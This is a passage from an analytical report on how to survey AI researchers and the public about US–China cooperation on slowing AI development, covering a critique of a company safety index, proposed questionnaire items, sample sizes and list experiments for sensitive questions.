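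As a result, the area's grades are a poor guide to who supports restraint. Zhipu received a D even though its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only head of the nine companies to have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban. Anthropic received a B+, and none of its leaders had signed. Zhang's signature is some of the best evidence that a Chinese developer's leader might accept limits, but Zhipu's grade doesn't reflect it. However, Zhipu also plans to build a model that trains itself, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the signature.

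The method also disadvantages companies that say little, whatever their reasons. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, and DeepSeek received a D− for information sharing. Another indicator rewards companies for reporting to a G7 scheme, although China is not in the G7. The institute tries to reduce this bias by giving its experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each area.

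The institute also has a stake in some of the results. It hosts the Statement on Superintelligence and counts a company's endorsement of it as an indicator. One of the experts, Stuart Russell, signed the statement. The grades may still be right, but outsiders cannot check how much the experts agreed because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

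The index is more useful for checking whether companies act on what they say. The institute found that public messages from leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments were not a reliable guide to safety practice. This finding is also a reason to be cautious about compilations of statements.

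### What would a better questionnaire ask?

"Do you support cooperation with China?" is a poor survey question, partly because it does not specify a rung on the ladder of engagement.

A yes-or-no question leaves out the conditions people attach to their positions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a pause only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. A respondent with the same view might answer yes or no depending on whether they imagine China complying or cheating.

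Finally, the question does not specify the alternative. Someone might prefer a slowdown with China to a race, but prefer a slowdown by the United States alone even more.

A better questionnaire would ask about each rung separately. Respondents could rate the following from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support), compared with both countries continuing as they are. The American and Chinese governments should:

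1. hold regular talks on AI risk without making commitments;
2. share methods for testing and controlling AI models;
3. promptly warn each other of serious AI accidents;
4. have their specialists jointly develop ways to check each other's chips and training runs;
5. each hold back its largest training runs for as long as the other does;
6. accept a binding halt beyond a fixed limit, which neither may end on its own.

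Respondents would rate each item twice, once assuming that independent checks show China is keeping its side of the arrangement, and once assuming that nobody can tell whether it is. The difference between the two ratings would show how much a person's support depends on verification. A version in which inspectors had caught China cheating would be less informative for the upper rungs, because almost everyone would oppose continuing.

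Further questions would cover the alternative and the reasons behind each answer:

| What it measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Alternative to an agreement | If China refused any agreement, should the United States speed up, keep its present pace, slow down only as far as its lead allows, or stop? |
| Export controls | Should the United States relax its chip controls in return for a slowdown that it could verify? |
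| Risk from competition | If both countries keep competing, what is the chance that people permanently lose control of AI by 2050? |
| Risk after a slowdown | What is that chance if both countries slow down and each can check the other? |
| Expected cheating | If China agreed to a slowdown with inspections, what is the chance that its government would secretly break the agreement within five years? |
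| Cost of losing | If China gained a lasting lead in superintelligence and kept it under control, how good would the outcome be, from 0 (as bad as human extinction) to 100 (the best possible)? |

The last two questions separate two kinds of distrust. A person may expect China to cheat without thinking Chinese leadership would be a disaster, or fear Chinese leadership but expect China to keep an agreement it can't easily evade. Verification could reassure people who expect cheating, but would do much less for those who object to a world led by Beijing. Chinese respondents would answer the same questions with the countries reversed, and both groups could estimate the chance that their own government would cheat.

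Asking about risk and distrust separately would let an analyst work out how each affects support for a slowdown. Suppose that each extra point of fear raises support by one point and each extra point of distrust lowers it by one. If distrust rose point for point with fear, the two effects would cancel, and average support would be the same at every level of fear. An analyst who measured only fear would wrongly conclude that it made no difference.

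The sample would have to be fairly large. The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders included 59 people. If a random sample of that size showed a correlation of 0.3 between fear and support, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.05 and 0.52. With 200 people, the range would be 0.17 to 0.42.

Interviews could help test a questionnaire's wording first. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that AI researchers and engineers are geopolitical actors and proposes working with them to design tools for reflecting on that role. Reis collected no data on their views, but researchers could similarly help draft a questionnaire by pointing out terms, such as "slowdown", that people interpret differently.

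### Has anyone measured fear of AI and distrust of China together?

No published study appears to have measured both risk estimates and distrust of China in the same AI researchers, although a thorough search might find one. Zhang and colleagues came closest. They asked about AI safety, competition with China and trust in Chinese companies, but the extended abstract of their study does not include correlations between the answers. These questions are also indirect measures, since a researcher can want more safety research without expecting a catastrophe, or distrust Tencent without expecting Beijing to break a treaty.

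*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, includes a little evidence on China. Participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, and a professor from China described the country's companies as "very application oriented". The interviewer sought out contrarians to capture a range of reasoning, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how many researchers hold any view.

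Surveys of the public are more advanced than surveys of AI researchers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured people's perception of AI risk separately from their internationalism, or willingness to solve global problems together even if that means giving up some national sovereignty. People who saw more risk preferred regulation that put safety ahead of innovation, while more internationalist people preferred international to national governance. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

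This suggests that wanting AI to be safer and wanting countries to govern it together are partly separate attitudes, at least among the public. It does not measure distrust between the United States and China, since a person can favour international rules but doubt that a particular rival would obey them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey about military AI, comes closer to measuring that distrust. Its American respondents rated China and said whether unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. An analyst could use those answers to see whether Americans' views of China are related to their views of this threat, but could not assume that the same pattern holds among AI researchers.

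### Could a survey cover experts in both countries?

Finke proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and which ways of dealing with each are most promising. The survey is meant to help the two countries agree on when it would be safe to relax limits on AI development. Finke expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks the survey could reveal unexpected common ground. He also thinks experts' beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent.

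The proposal does not include questions about cooperation itself. Two groups of experts might agree completely about the danger and the technical remedies, yet each expect the other's government to cheat. Adding the questions about rungs, compliance and distrust would show whether they do, but would also make the survey much more sensitive.

A Chinese researcher might reasonably fear the consequences of supporting a binding halt that Beijing rejects, or of expressing doubt that the Chinese government would keep its word. Even an anonymous survey may not feel anonymous, as Corvino and Li found when they had to collect students' WeChat IDs to pay them. If Chinese respondents gave safe answers and Americans gave frank ones, the survey would exaggerate the differences between the two countries on some questions and hide them on others.

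American respondents are not entirely free to speak either. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former employees complained in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Some groups are so small that a job title, employer and country would identify a person. Organisers could publish results only for larger groups, but they would then lose some of the comparisons that make the survey worthwhile.

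A list experiment can protect individuals' privacy better. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "My government would secretly break an agreement to slow AI development". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell whether a particular person agrees with it unless that person agrees with all four statements or none.

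This protection makes the estimates less precise. With 200 respondents and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points, compared with 7 for a direct question. Reducing it to 7 would take about 3,100 respondents, six times as many as answered Zhang and colleagues' survey.
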